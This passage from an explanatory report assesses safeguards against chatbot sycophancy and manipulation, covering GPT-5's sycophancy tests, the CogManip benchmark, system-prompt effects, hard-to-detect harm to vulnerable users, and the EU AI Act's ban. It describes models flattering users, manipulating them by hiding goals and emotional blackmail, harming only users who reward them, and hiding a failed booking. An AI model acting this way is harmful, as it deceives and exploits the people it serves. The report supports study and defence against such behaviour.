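The *GPT-5 System Card*, published three months later, includes a section on sycophancy, which is good evidence that OpenAI added the tests. On the company's test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI designed the test and graded its own models, but the measurements on real conversations make it less likely that GPT-5 had only learned to pass the test.

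It's harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. It doesn't seem to have described a case in which testers' doubts about a model's personality stopped a release that had good ratings, but it could easily have kept such a decision private.

The goblin habit shows that tests designed for an earlier problem can miss a new one. It grew across several releases after OpenAI had made these promises, and a test for sycophancy wouldn't be expected to detect it. The company had warned that its evaluations wouldn't catch everything.

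### Testing for manipulation

Tests for manipulation are less settled than tests for sycophancy. *CogManip*, one of the larger manipulation tests, covers 1,000 situations in which a person wants emotional support or help with a decision, such as what to buy or which career to choose. GPT-4o plays the person for four turns, and a GPT-4o judge scores the model being tested from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics, for a maximum of 150.

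Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine. These four are among the more capable models, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower. Greater capability may make manipulation easier, but doesn't seem to make it inevitable. Companies have since released newer models, so the scores don't describe the best systems available in December 2026.

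The scores also don't measure how often these models manipulate people by default. The prompt called each model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention that it was guiding the user. Hiding an intention and pretending to be neutral were two of the three most common tactics, with average scores above 3. A model could score points for these simply by following its instructions.

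The judge's instructions probably raised the scores further. Under them, even one extra sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation if the model had planned it, and they included the warning "Do not give 0 lightly!" Standardised scores from the judge and human annotators had a correlation of 0.459, so they shared only about a fifth of their variation. That is enough to compare models roughly but not to judge a single conversation.

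*CogManip* also reports that simulated users resisted less when models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance, and the simulated user's instructions gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering when the model targeted a weakness. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about real people. Akbulut and colleagues' study is better evidence, and it found no simple link between using more tactics and changing more minds.

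The most useful result for developers is that changing the system prompt can reduce some forms of manipulation. A prompt telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect users' autonomy and give complete information lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. A prompt pressing it to reach a particular outcome or keep the user talking raised those scores by 0.70 and 0.36 respectively. The autonomy prompt also made some milder tactics, such as vagueness, more common. Neither prompt made much difference to how well users resisted GPT-5.4. Companies can easily add a prompt as a safeguard, but an operator who wants more engagement can just as easily change it.

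*CogManip* gives its simulated users weaknesses, unlike most sycophancy tests. A test on typical users can miss a model that treats a few people badly. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice only to the 2% of users who reward it. A test of 100 conversations with randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them. A much larger test would include some, but the measured failure rate would still be at most 2%, which might look acceptable.

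Developers can avoid this by creating test users who are isolated, dependent on the chatbot or determined to hear one answer, and reporting the results for each group separately. They also need to run these tests with memory switched on and over long conversations, because a model may need several messages to identify the kind of user. Tests of inoculated models should include some prompts that resemble the training instructions. These tests may still miss the clue a model uses to tell users apart, which in Williams and colleagues' simulation could be just a user's favourite colour.

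### The European ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

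A second ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's ban probably covers unintended manipulation, including manipulation that results from drift, if the other conditions are met. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", it applies when a system has either "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Act's introduction says that a company need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, which don't bind the courts, also say that the ban can cover a system that manipulates people without its provider or deployer intending it.

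Those conditions exclude much of the behaviour that worries researchers. A chatbot that hides a failed booking deceives the user, but a lost holiday is unlikely to count as significant harm. Open flattery may not count as a manipulative technique. Advice that persuades a recovering addict to take a dangerous drug comes much closer to meeting the conditions, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's technique, rather than the person's existing wish, led to the decision. Gullibility and loneliness aren't listed as protected vulnerabilities, although some gullible or lonely people will be covered because of their age or circumstances.

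The ban therefore gives companies a strong reason to look for severe manipulation, but it doesn't give them or regulators a way to detect it. The table includes the safeguards from earlier sections and rates only the evidence that they prevent drift.

| Safeguard | Route addressed | Strength of evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful text | Pretraining text | Mixed; small models only | Filtering alone made one model less safe |
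| Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals | Pretraining text | Moderate for harmful requests; untested for flattery | May not carry over to large models |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | Pretraining text | Strong in small models, weak in a larger one | A few later examples may override them |
| Inoculation prompting | Example answers | Moderate; several models and habits | Similar prompts can bring the behaviour back |
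| Preventive steering and activation capping | Shifts in character | Moderate in open models | With capping, many harmful persona prompts still work |
| Penalty on agreement | Reward training | Strong in theory; little testing | Needs a reliable detector; an average can hide vulnerable users |
| Less weight on user ratings | User feedback | Weak to moderate | Trained raters also miss convincing errors |
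| Safety data and judge filters | User feedback | Mixed, in simulations | Models learned subtler kinds of harm |
| Removing a faulty reward | Reward training | Moderate; one well-documented case | The habit can survive in reused answers |
| Written principles | Post-training and system prompts | Mixed | A model can endorse a rule without following it |
| Sycophancy tests before launch | Release of new versions | Moderate | Can miss rare users and new habits |
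| Power to block a launch over behaviour | Release of new versions | Weak; no public example | Depends on the company acting against good ratings |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Sale and use | Too little evidence to judge | Covers only significant harm, which is hard to prove |
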